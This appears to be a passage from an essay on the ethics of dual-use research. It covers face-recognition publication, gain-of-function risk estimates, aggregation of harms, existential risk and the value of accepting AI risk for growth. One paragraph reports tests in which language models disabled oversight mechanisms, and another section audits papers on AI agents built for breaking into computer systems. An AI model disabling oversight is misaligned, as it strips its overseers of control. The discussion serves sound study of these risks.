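Publishing also has to be better than the laboratory's other options. The team could keep the software private and run searches for rescuers itself. That might give an 80% chance of finding 300 people and a 60% chance of wrongful stops worth −50, with almost no risk to protesters. The total would be +210, so publishing would be better than doing nothing but worse than running the searches privately.

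### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing research can enable misuse and also help people defend against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which effect is larger.

Publication helps attackers most if they couldn't have got the knowledge otherwise and can understand and use it without much further work. The most capable attackers can often make the discovery themselves, and the least capable can't readily use it, so the people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls into the zone depends on what the researchers release. The ideas in a paper mainly help skilled people, the code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

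The same two conditions apply to defenders, as do three others: how many people will start working on a defence once they hear of the threat, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the possibility that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

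Their main example of research that is usually safe to publish is the discovery of a flaw in a piece of software, at least once its maker has had time to prepare a repair. They mention face recognition only as an example of possible misuse, but the same factors give a very different result for it:

| Question | A flaw in a program | A better face-recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Rich governments could, but most stalkers and small police forces couldn't |
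| How much work would they still have to do? | Little, if the publication includes working attack code | Little, if it includes the trained model and they have a gallery of named faces |
| Do defenders learn something they need? | Yes, because the maker can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about | Not much, since people already know that cameras can identify them |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw, often within weeks | No technical repair, because people can't change their faces |
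| Can the defence reach everyone? | Yes, through automatic updates | Only slowly, through laws or by persuading people to cover their faces |

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Face recognition exploits the even more basic habit of going out with one's face uncovered.

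Some face-recognition research helps defenders. For example, a test showing that a system often misidentifies members of one ethnic group could help a wrongly arrested man challenge the match. But researchers can publish these error rates without publishing a better model.

The labels "attacker" and "defender" also work only if everyone agrees who is in the wrong. A paper on glasses that fool face recognition would help both protesters and murderers hide from the police. Anyone using the framework has to decide beforehand whom to call the attacker, and people who disagree about police surveillance will decide differently.

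Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude, from argument rather than measurement, that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so the other benefits of open science could still justify publishing work that helps attackers more than defenders.

### An attempt to count the deaths

Real estimates are much harder to come by than invented ones, as a dispute over influenza research showed. Researchers had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model of human influenza. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous in this way. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated how many deaths such work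 might cause by accident:

1. US laboratories reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory.
2. Models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak. Together these give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about seven billion. The new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected.
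4. Multiplying everything gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

The article's low-end estimate mistakenly gives a pandemic death toll of 2 million. Its inputs produce about 17 million, which also fits the final figure of 2,000.

An expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year means that nobody would die in almost every year, but there would always be a tiny chance of a catastrophe. The high estimate is 700 times the low one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby presented the calculation as an illustration for others to correct. It covered only accidents. They wanted experts to make a separate estimate for deliberate misuse, the risk most relevant to dual use.

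Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that the inputs were wrong. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records and adjusted them for the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam:

| Adjustment | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and only ten people had access to his laboratory | About 14 times |
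| Staff work through gloves in airtight cabinets, with special training and equipment | 10 times |
| Staff are vaccinated | About 3 times |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 times |
| An infected worker would give off less virus | 100 times |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 times |
| The altered virus spreads less easily than pandemic influenza | 2 times |

Together, these reductions amount to a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. He disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent.

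Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Even if no viral infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as three in 2,044, or about 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% they had used. They called the factor of ten for safer equipment arbitrary, said no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine, and thought vaccines and drugs would cut infectiousness by a factor of five to eight at best. Many workers in the original records had already been using vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier was partly counting that protection twice.

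Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. Carrying out the wrong tube bypasses the airtight cabinets, and the people who receive it may not be vaccinated or know that they need to quarantine.

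Fouchier was right to credit a laboratory for its own precautions. But he reduced the estimated likelihood of an accident by round factors of 10, 100 and 100, or 100,000 in total, based largely on his own judgment. An estimate this small is also very sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning behind it. If there is a 1% chance that he overlooked something and that the true risk is one in 10,000 a year, the low end of the 2014 range, then the overall risk is about one in a million a year, some 30,000 times his estimate.

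Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably be less dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would reduce the benefits as well as the risks. Supporters of the experiments said health agencies could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but agencies that relied on the results would be watching for a fairly harmless strain three times out of four.

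The benefits also depend on what else the money could fund. In their original article, Lipsitch and Inglesby compared the ferret experiments with safer influenza research and with public health work such as surveillance. Risky research might bring unforeseen benefits, but so might the alternatives. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) base a similar test on the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of medical research ethics. Under this test, an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that sufficiently offset the risk and that safer methods could not provide.

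The official US assessment didn't settle who was right. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports that the firm that carried it out was supposed to estimate the absolute risk of an accident, but so much data was missing that it could only say how risky some experiments were relative to others. The firm did find that human error was the largest source of risk, which supports the objection to Fouchier's figures. For example, someone was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But the error rates came mostly from aerospace and nuclear power, because hardly anyone had measured them in biology laboratories.

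The government lifted its pause in December 2017 after adopting a framework for deciding which experiments to fund, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. A team trying to estimate how often people would misuse tracking software would struggle to find data even as limited as a record of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years.

### Who bears the harm

Even with perfect estimates, the total of +170 wouldn't show the laboratory who gains from its tracking method and who is harmed by it. The families of missing people gain, while the protesters lose. *Gain-of-Function Research* treats this as a question of justice, and says risky research is harder to justify if the risks fall on some people more than others, if those people are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates them. All three would probably be true of protesters whose own government was hunting them.

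Economists sometimes approve of a policy if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Without payment, the losers remain worse off. A developer could insist that police forces compensate people they stop by mistake, which would make wrongful stops easier to justify. But no payment could make up for ten years in prison, and a government that jails its critics is unlikely to compensate them.

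Consent is also missing, as it usually is with street cameras. Gain-of-function research has the same problem because a pandemic would reach people everywhere. The ethical analysis therefore recommends that decisions reflect the public's values and attitude to risk as far as possible, and that other countries be involved. This is a weak substitute for consent when the harm falls on a minority. Voters may be happy for police to track a group they dislike, and protesters in one country can't vote in the country where the laboratory is.

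People who believe in rights also object to justifying a system by adding up its benefits and harms. If protesters have a right not to go to prison for protesting, a government can't justify jailing them by pointing out that the cameras used to identify them also found 4,000 missing people. Most people who believe in rights make exceptions to prevent a disaster, but failing to find more missing people would not usually count as one.

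This right makes less clear demands on the laboratory, which would only slightly raise the chance that somebody else jailed people. If people had a right against every such risk, nobody could publish a map. Rights therefore give a developer a strong reason not to supply a government that is likely to persecute people, but a weaker reason not to publish something that one government in twenty might abuse.

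A consequentialist can include some of these concerns in the calculation. For example, she might give double weight to harms that fall on people who gain nothing and get no compensation. Counting the harm to protesters twice would change the laboratory's total from +170 to −30.

### Convenience for millions and persecution for a few

In the laboratory's table, a million passengers each save a little time, which adds +90 to the total. Fifty million passengers would add +4,500, and the total would then favour publishing even if the protesters were certain to be persecuted. Aggregation means adding up benefits or harms to different people in this way, so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones.

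In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a famous example against letting many small benefits outweigh one person's serious harm. Heavy equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer can complain only about her own 15 minutes, a trivial complaint next to his, and no one suffers the viewers' combined disappointment.

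If this is right, a shorter wait on the platform can't justify the persecution of protesters, because no passenger could reasonably tell a prisoner that saving a few minutes was worth it. The laboratory's position is worse than the television station's in that it would be giving a government the means to do harm, while the station would only be slow to help Jones. But the persecution might never happen, whereas Jones is certainly in pain, and in that respect the laboratory's position is better.

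Consequentialists reply that people already accept such trades. In "Comparing Harms" (1997), Alastair Norcross used the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save some lives, but most people would rather get where they're going sooner, and few think this is monstrous. He argued that anyone who thinks small conveniences can never outweigh a death should want much lower limits.

Consequentialists also distrust intuitions about very large numbers, because nobody can imagine the disappointment of a billion viewers. They can also argue by small steps. An hour of agony for one person seems less bad than almost as much agony for each of a thousand people, which seems less bad than slightly milder pain for each of a million. After enough steps, the pain is only mild annoyance for an enormous number of people. Anyone who accepts every step has to accept that this is worse than Jones's hour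 of agony.

Scanlon's defenders have a good answer about speed limits. Nearly everyone who shares the risks of traffic also shares its benefits, so each person could accept the risks for her own sake. Surveillance is different because its risks are so uneven. The software poses little danger to a commuter who never goes to a protest and a lot to an opposition organiser, but it saves them both the same few minutes. The argument from small steps is harder to answer, and philosophers who reject its conclusion disagree about which step is wrong.

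A developer can avoid that puzzle by leaving mere convenience out of the sum whenever the harm is something like persecution, and checking whether the serious benefits are enough. Without the passengers, the laboratory's total falls to +80, and publishing stops being worthwhile at a 7% chance of persecution rather than about 9%. Publishing might still be right, but the reason would be the missing people, whose claims are serious enough to weigh against the protesters'. Scanlon allows that numbers can matter when the harms on each side are comparable.

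In practice, a careful consequentialist would often agree with her. Persecution frightens many more people than it jails, so counting prisoners probably understates the harm. A station can also manage its crowds with a tracker that doesn't match people between cameras, so passengers could have the convenience without putting any protesters at risk.

### How AI researchers weigh these things in practice

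In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, mostly about the risks of much more advanced future AI systems. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), the questions ranged from what the researchers saw as the largest benefits and risks of AI to what attitudes they would like their colleagues to have.

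Some of the researchers' answers could be treated as estimates in an expected-value calculation. Those who doubted that advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals often said that testing would catch the problem before release, or that normal research would solve it. Eleven thought the danger was smaller than other large risks facing humanity, and 17 were more worried that people would misuse AI. Other answers were about who should work on the problem. Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on making advanced AI do what people intend, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Some of the rest said it wasn't their problem or that they had other priorities.

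Five or six months later, 51% of those Gates contacted again said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. People who agree to an interview about AI risk may be unusually interested in it. The interviews and follow-up also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers' opinions may well have changed since.

Published papers give more direct evidence of what researchers do about misuse. Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that describe AI agents for breaking into computer systems. The stated purpose is usually penetration testing, in which the owner of a system agrees to an attack in order to find its weak points. But anyone who has such an agent can aim it at somebody who hasn't agreed. The search, which they ran in June 2026, turned up the following:

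- All 54 papers named someone who would benefit.
- 57% recognised that people could misuse the agent.
- 44% described both good and bad effects.
- 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as withholding the code for security reasons or advising defenders on how to stop AI attackers in particular.
- 7%, or four papers, explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and gave a decision.

If general security advice also counts as a countermeasure, the 15% rises to about a third. Precautions during the experiment were far more common. In 91% of the papers, the researchers described measures such as running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its actions. Those measures protect the laboratory and its immediate surroundings, but not the public once someone else has the code.

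Happe and Cito could record only what was in the papers. In 43% of them, the researchers didn't mention whether their agent was available, and some may have kept it private for safety. A researcher could also reasonably decide that the risk was too small to need a countermeasure, but that decision requires weighing the risk, and surprisingly only four papers include any such weighing.

Researchers who recognised the danger weren't noticeably more cautious about release. Among papers that included the code or the attack prompts, 70% recognised dual use, compared with 44% of papers that included neither. Perhaps researchers who are about to release something feel more need to discuss its risks.

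The usual defence of publishing software flaws doesn't fit these agents well. Most automate attacks that security experts already know, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new flaw that a software maker could repair. The harm an agent can do may also grow after publication, because anyone can connect it to a better language model. Only two papers mentioned that future models would make their agent more open to abuse. For much the same reason, Shevlane and Dafoe recommended in 2020 that researchers consider the whole family of methods that might follow from a paper.

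Conferences have tried to make researchers think about harm by requiring them to write about it, as NeurIPS did with its broader-impact statements. Happe and Cito conclude from Ashurst and colleagues' 2022 analysis of those statements that such a requirement alone doesn't lead researchers to deal with the harms.

Some computer security conferences now ask for more. USENIX Security requires authors to say who might be affected, weigh the harms against the benefits, explain why they went ahead, and list either their countermeasures or the risks they left in place. Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito doubt the rules will do much, because authors can meet most of them by describing harms without preventing any. They would rather conferences asked authors what concrete steps they took to prevent misuse and how much of the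 remaining harm they were prepared to accept.

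## Why existential risk differs from other harms

When tracking software does harm, people can still ban it, free the protesters it helped jail, and design the next system differently. Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to make such corrections, and many philosophers think these catastrophes need separate treatment.

### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a desirable future. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilization survives but has little or no value. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes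 Ord's general definition, a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and his explanation that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of animals, the environment or whatever species might succeed ours.

A global catastrophe can kill a great many people without being existential. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. A nuclear war could be far worse than any of them and still not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery, such as the loss of a resource that rebuilding requires.

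### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is in a class of its own. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. In a world of eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Going by deaths alone, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and extinction.

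Parfit thinks the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much larger than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survive, about 80 million today, almost all of human history may still be to come.

He expects two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements that nobody would live to make.

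Parfit also predicted that most people would disagree with him. Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested this by giving 1,251 members of the British public variations on his comparison, according to The Psychologist. Most people didn't treat extinction as uniquely bad until the researchers prompted them to think about its long-term consequences. Reflection may have corrected a hasty answer, or the prompts may have pushed people towards Parfit's view.

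### Which differences hold up

Extinction is so bad because nothing of value to people would be left to build on. Permanence alone doesn't make a loss grave, since a burnt painting is also gone for good. Murder is just as final for the victim, but her family, the courts and her city carry on. A long dictatorship falls somewhere between murder and extinction, because it can ruin several generations and still end.

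*Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.* Engineers made flying safer partly by investigating crashes, and biologists could argue about laboratory accidents because they had records of some. People can never have a record of human extinction, whether humanity has been safe or lucky. Bostrom thinks surviving asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years is still fairly good evidence that they won't kill everyone this century. Humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies. He concludes that people have to foresee these dangers and take good enough precautions the first time, which he admits few institutions can do consistently.

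This difference is real but a matter of degree. People can learn from near misses and smaller failures of the same kind, if there are any. Survivors can learn from a single death or the fall of a dictatorship.

Extinction would leave nobody to sue or receive compensation, so the threat of having to pay doesn't deter anyone from risking it. With other harms, even murder, a court can order payments to the victim's family, and a company that expects lawsuits after an accident has a reason to prevent accidents. The company's owners would also die in an extinction, which should make them careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of what they would be risking.

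*In an existential catastrophe, all later generations are lost.* Ordinary harms cause far smaller losses. After a murder, the victim can have no more children, but other people go on having them. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there are at least $10^{16}$ lives to come. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Even a terrible dictatorship usually leaves its victims' grandchildren a chance of something better. During the Cold War, people debated whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communist rule or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought this question too narrow, perhaps most importantly because it leaves out a nuclear war's effect on future generations.

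One objection to existential risk is that people bear it without agreeing to it or gaining from it. The same is true of protesters whose government hunts them with software someone else built, so this objection isn't specific to extinction. Existential risk is worse in that nobody can move out of its reach. It may also be fairer, because a developer who endangers everyone endangers herself and her children, and a farmer who never heard of her might benefit from the medicines her system discovers.

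### Why repetition matters

Being unable to recover from a failure matters most when people take the same kind of risk repeatedly. Suppose humanity can play a game that multiplies everyone's welfare by 1.5 with 99% probability and kills everyone with 1% probability. The expected result of one round is

$$0.99 \times 1.5 + 0.01 \times 0 = 1.485$$

times the current level of welfare. Someone who goes only by expected value should therefore play, and should play again after every win, because the calculation is the same each time. After $n$ rounds, expected welfare is $1.485^n$ times what it was, and the chance that anyone is alive is $0.99^n$.

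| Rounds | Chance of survival | Expected welfare compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.485 times |
| 10 | 90% | 52 times |
| 100 | 37% | about $10^{17}$ times |
| 500 | 0.7% | about $10^{86}$ times |

The average keeps rising because the few worlds that survive are rich enough to offset all the ones that don't. But a policy of always playing will almost certainly end humanity.

An ordinary loss doesn't have this effect. If the bad outcome only halved welfare, a typical run of 100 rounds would include one halving and 99 gains, and people would end up vastly better off. They could also stop playing after the first bad round.

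Welfare can't grow by a factor of $10^{17}$. If it could reach at most 100 times its present level, the twelfth win would reach that limit, and further rounds would add only risk. The limit makes the game less paradoxical, but twelve rounds still carry an 11% chance of killing everyone.

Many small risks can add up to a large one, as in a chain of model releases, even if no single person chooses to take them all. If 100 developers each take an independent 1% risk of causing extinction, together they have about a 63% chance of causing it.

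All this assumes that each round brings a new, independent risk. Sometimes, though, a 1% risk means a 1% chance that a technology is deadly from the start. In that case, surviving the first round shows that it isn't, and the chance of surviving 100 rounds is still 99%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a single trial that humanity either survives or doesn't. Actual AI development probably falls somewhere between these two cases. Each new generation of systems is similar enough to the last for the last one's record to be informative, but it can also do things that no earlier system could.

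### Counting only the people alive today

The case for taking extinction seriously holds even if we count only people alive today. There are more than eight billion of them, so a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to more than eight million expected deaths. That is nearly six times Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the expected deaths from a year of dangerous influenza research in one laboratory.

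This argument doesn't show that extinction is different in kind, because a 0.1% chance of killing 99% of people comes to almost the same number of expected deaths as a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who counts only present people has a very strong reason to prevent either war in Parfit's comparison, but must accept that the step from peace to the first war is larger than the step from the first war to the second.

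Some philosophers think that only present people should count. On these person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Parfit (2017) sets out a strict version, which implies that if everybody chose to have no children and humanity died out, this would be neither worse nor wrong, because it would be worse for nobody. Parfit considers the view deeply mistaken but not obviously so.

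*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes the further view of antinatalists that choosing extinction would be obligatory even if the additional people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. But this is a claim about creating people. Someone could accept either this claim or the strict person-affecting view and still think it monstrous to kill the people who already exist, so neither view would excuse a developer who risked everyone's lives.

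People can also value humanity's future without treating each additional happy life as a benefit. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes the view that humanity is itself valuable and that people have reason to conserve it, as they might conserve an old forest. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. These views support Parfit's ranking, but they don't produce numbers like $10^{16}$, so they help less in deciding how much to sacrifice.

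### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. He argues that people still overstate the value of reducing existential risk, and that those who think the risk is high overstate that value most.

His main model, in *High risk, low reward*, assumes that every century of human life has the same value $v$ and the same chance $r$ of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then

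$$V = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% a century, this is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose we halve the risk for this century alone, from 20% to 10%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries (this one and an expected four more), so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk gains only one century, because later dangers will probably destroy most of what was saved.

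One reply is that the danger may be temporary. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he and others hope that humanity will learn to manage its new technologies and then be fairly safe. Thorstad agrees that reducing existential risk could again be very valuable if the dangerous period were short and the later risk very low. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

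In the model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries if the risk stays high for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. If it stays high for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period of danger. Hopes that humanity will become wiser are short on detail. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord himself thinks nearly all the risk comes from human technology, and a hostile superintelligence could probably follow people to Mars.

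In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that calculations like Bostrom's assume an enormous future population. Birth rates are below replacement in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

If that is right, it undermines Parfit's comparison as well as Bostrom's numbers. If the 80 million survivors of the first war had as few children as people do in the projection, about 99% of future lives would be lost along with 99% of present ones, and extinction would be only slightly worse. Parfit's ranking, at least for someone who counts lives, depends on the survivors' descendants filling the world again. They might well do so, since birth rates fell as countries became richer and more urban, and the war would leave the world poorer and less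 urban.

Thorstad's conclusions are also sensitive to small probabilities. In a reply to a reader, he grants that, under many assumptions, reducing risk is astronomically valuable if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the period of danger is short and later risk is very low. He answers that several objections together can lower this value by orders of magnitude, even if no single objection can lower it enough. He also leaves out AI, which may be the most important case. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a well-meaning superintelligence in overall control might neutralise the other existential risks, which is one way the period of danger could end quickly.

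Thorstad mostly asks how much good someone can do by spending money to reduce risk. A developer who might add to the risk faces a different question, and the answer under his model is fairly demanding. If the risk is already 20% a century, adding one percentage point loses 5% of the value of a century. That loss is equivalent to five years of everyone's life, though it isn't astronomical. Thorstad also accepts that some efforts to reduce risk might be worthwhile just for the people alive today.

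### Whether AI belongs in this class

Even if extinction is a special kind of harm, AI may not be the kind of technology that causes it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is better compared to electricity or the internet than to a new species that might take over. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and changes in how people and organisations work, which they expect to take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because operators will want evidence that a system is reliable in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones.

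If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the harms of AI will mostly be ordinary. Systems will fail in small ways first, and people will survive to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They would rather make society resilient than restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because they think that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

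The argument that slow adoption limits harm is a good one for hospitals and power stations, whose managers can wait for evidence. It is much weaker when one reckless user could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a discovery that is easy to use, extremely destructive and impossible to defend against. He thinks nuclear weapons might have been like this if they hadn't required rare and expensive material. An AI system that helped people design pathogens might bring such a discovery closer, even if few people used the system and it had no goals of its own. Developers may also give a system access to their own computers long before any hospital would buy it.

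Both sides can cite the tests in which language models disabled oversight mechanisms. The tests suggest that AI can act against its operators' wishes, which supports the pessimists. But researchers also found the problem while it was small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The two sides disagree largely about whether researchers will keep catching such problems early, or whether a sufficiently capable system could behave well until a first serious failure from which humanity could not recover.

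Doubt about this doesn't reduce the risk to zero. Someone who thought Narayanan and Kapoor were 90% likely to be right, and put the chance of extinction at 1% if they were wrong, would still estimate the overall chance of extinction to be at least 0.1%, which implies more than eight million expected deaths.

### Whether surveillance could make tyranny permanent

Surveillance might help to bring about Ord's permanent dystopia, even though it can't kill everyone. Bostrom suggests that surveillance everywhere, combined with mind-control drugs, might make a regime impossible to overthrow.

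Dictatorships have usually fallen because opponents organised, soldiers refused orders, rivals within the government turned on the leader, or foreign armies invaded. Software that matches people between cameras makes it much harder for opponents to organise, and it can replace human informers, who might change sides. If machines replaced soldiers too, the regime would no longer depend on anyone's obedience.

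For the loss to be permanent, though, the regime would have to keep every one of these routes closed. It would probably have to control the whole world, because an outside rival could otherwise defeat or outlast it. Even a small risk of collapse would also add up over time. If a world dictatorship had a 5% chance of falling in each decade, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. That would still be an appalling prospect, since it would last about two centuries on average.

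Whether such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. Under the first definition, a regime that eventually fell would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential would have survived. Under the second, the same regime would still count if it had a 90% chance of lasting forever when it took power, because most of the future's expected value would have been lost that day.

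A tool that matches people across one city's cameras is very far from posing an existential risk, and its developer should worry about ordinary harms. Global surveillance built for safety is a harder case. Bostrom thinks some future dangers might require every state to monitor every significant group or individual within its territory, because a single person could otherwise use a weapon that nobody can defend against. He also warns that monitoring on this scale could produce a permanent totalitarian regime, and that governments could exploit speculative fears to justify restricting freedom. A developer who helped build such a system to prevent one existential risk might therefore create another.

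## How much existential risk a benefit could justify

Suppose an AI system would probably cure most diseases but might kill everyone. A developer who refuses to accept any risk would let people die of those diseases to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. If she accepts some risk, she has to say how much.

### The break-even risk

Let $V$ be the welfare that everyone alive today can expect if nobody ever builds the system. If it works, it adds a share $b$ to that welfare. With probability $p$ it kills everyone instead. For people alive today, building it is at least as good as never building it if

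$$(1-p)(1+b)V \ge V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \le \frac{b}{1+b}$$

If the system would make their lives 50% better, $b$ is 0.5 and the limit is one third. At that risk they have a two-thirds chance of getting $1.5V$, which is worth $V$ on average.

Future generations can change this limit enormously. Suppose their welfare is worth $1{,}000V$ and the system would do nothing for them. A catastrophe would then destroy their whole future to give present people another $0.5V$, and the limit falls to

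$$\frac{0.5}{1{,}001.5} \approx 0.05\%$$

But if the system would also make future lives 50% better, the possible gain grows along with the possible loss, and the limit returns to one third. So caring about future generations doesn't automatically make someone cautious about AI.

All these limits compare building the system now with never building it. Usually a developer can also wait and get the benefit later. Suppose the risk today is 10%, and waiting five years would reduce the benefit to present people by an eighth, because some would die first and the rest would enjoy it for less time. Launching now is worth $0.9 \times 1.5V = 1.35V$. Waiting is worth $1.4375V$ multiplied by the chance of survival, so it is better if five years of safety research can cut the risk to about 6% or less.

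If we also count the future, worth $1{,}000V$, and assume that later generations gain 50% whether the system arrives this year or in five years, waiting is better if it cuts the risk from 10% to 9.996%. Someone who would accept a one-in-three risk rather than never have AI should therefore still wait five years for that tiny improvement in safety.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this reasoning to Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and opposes giving extinction risk so much weight. Anyone who counts only people alive today will agree that a delay must improve safety by much more than that to be worthwhile.

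### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The share $b$ depends on how much better off people would be if AI made them far richer, which is a difficult question. The economist Charles Jones built a model to answer it in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in 2024. In the model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the wealth.

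Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes $c$, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6 today. Another year of AI then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, in lives that might be lost, and brings 10% in growth. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so $v$ rises. They should stop when it reaches $g/\delta$, which is 10.

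How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called gamma ($\gamma$). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

| Gamma | How long to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
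| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
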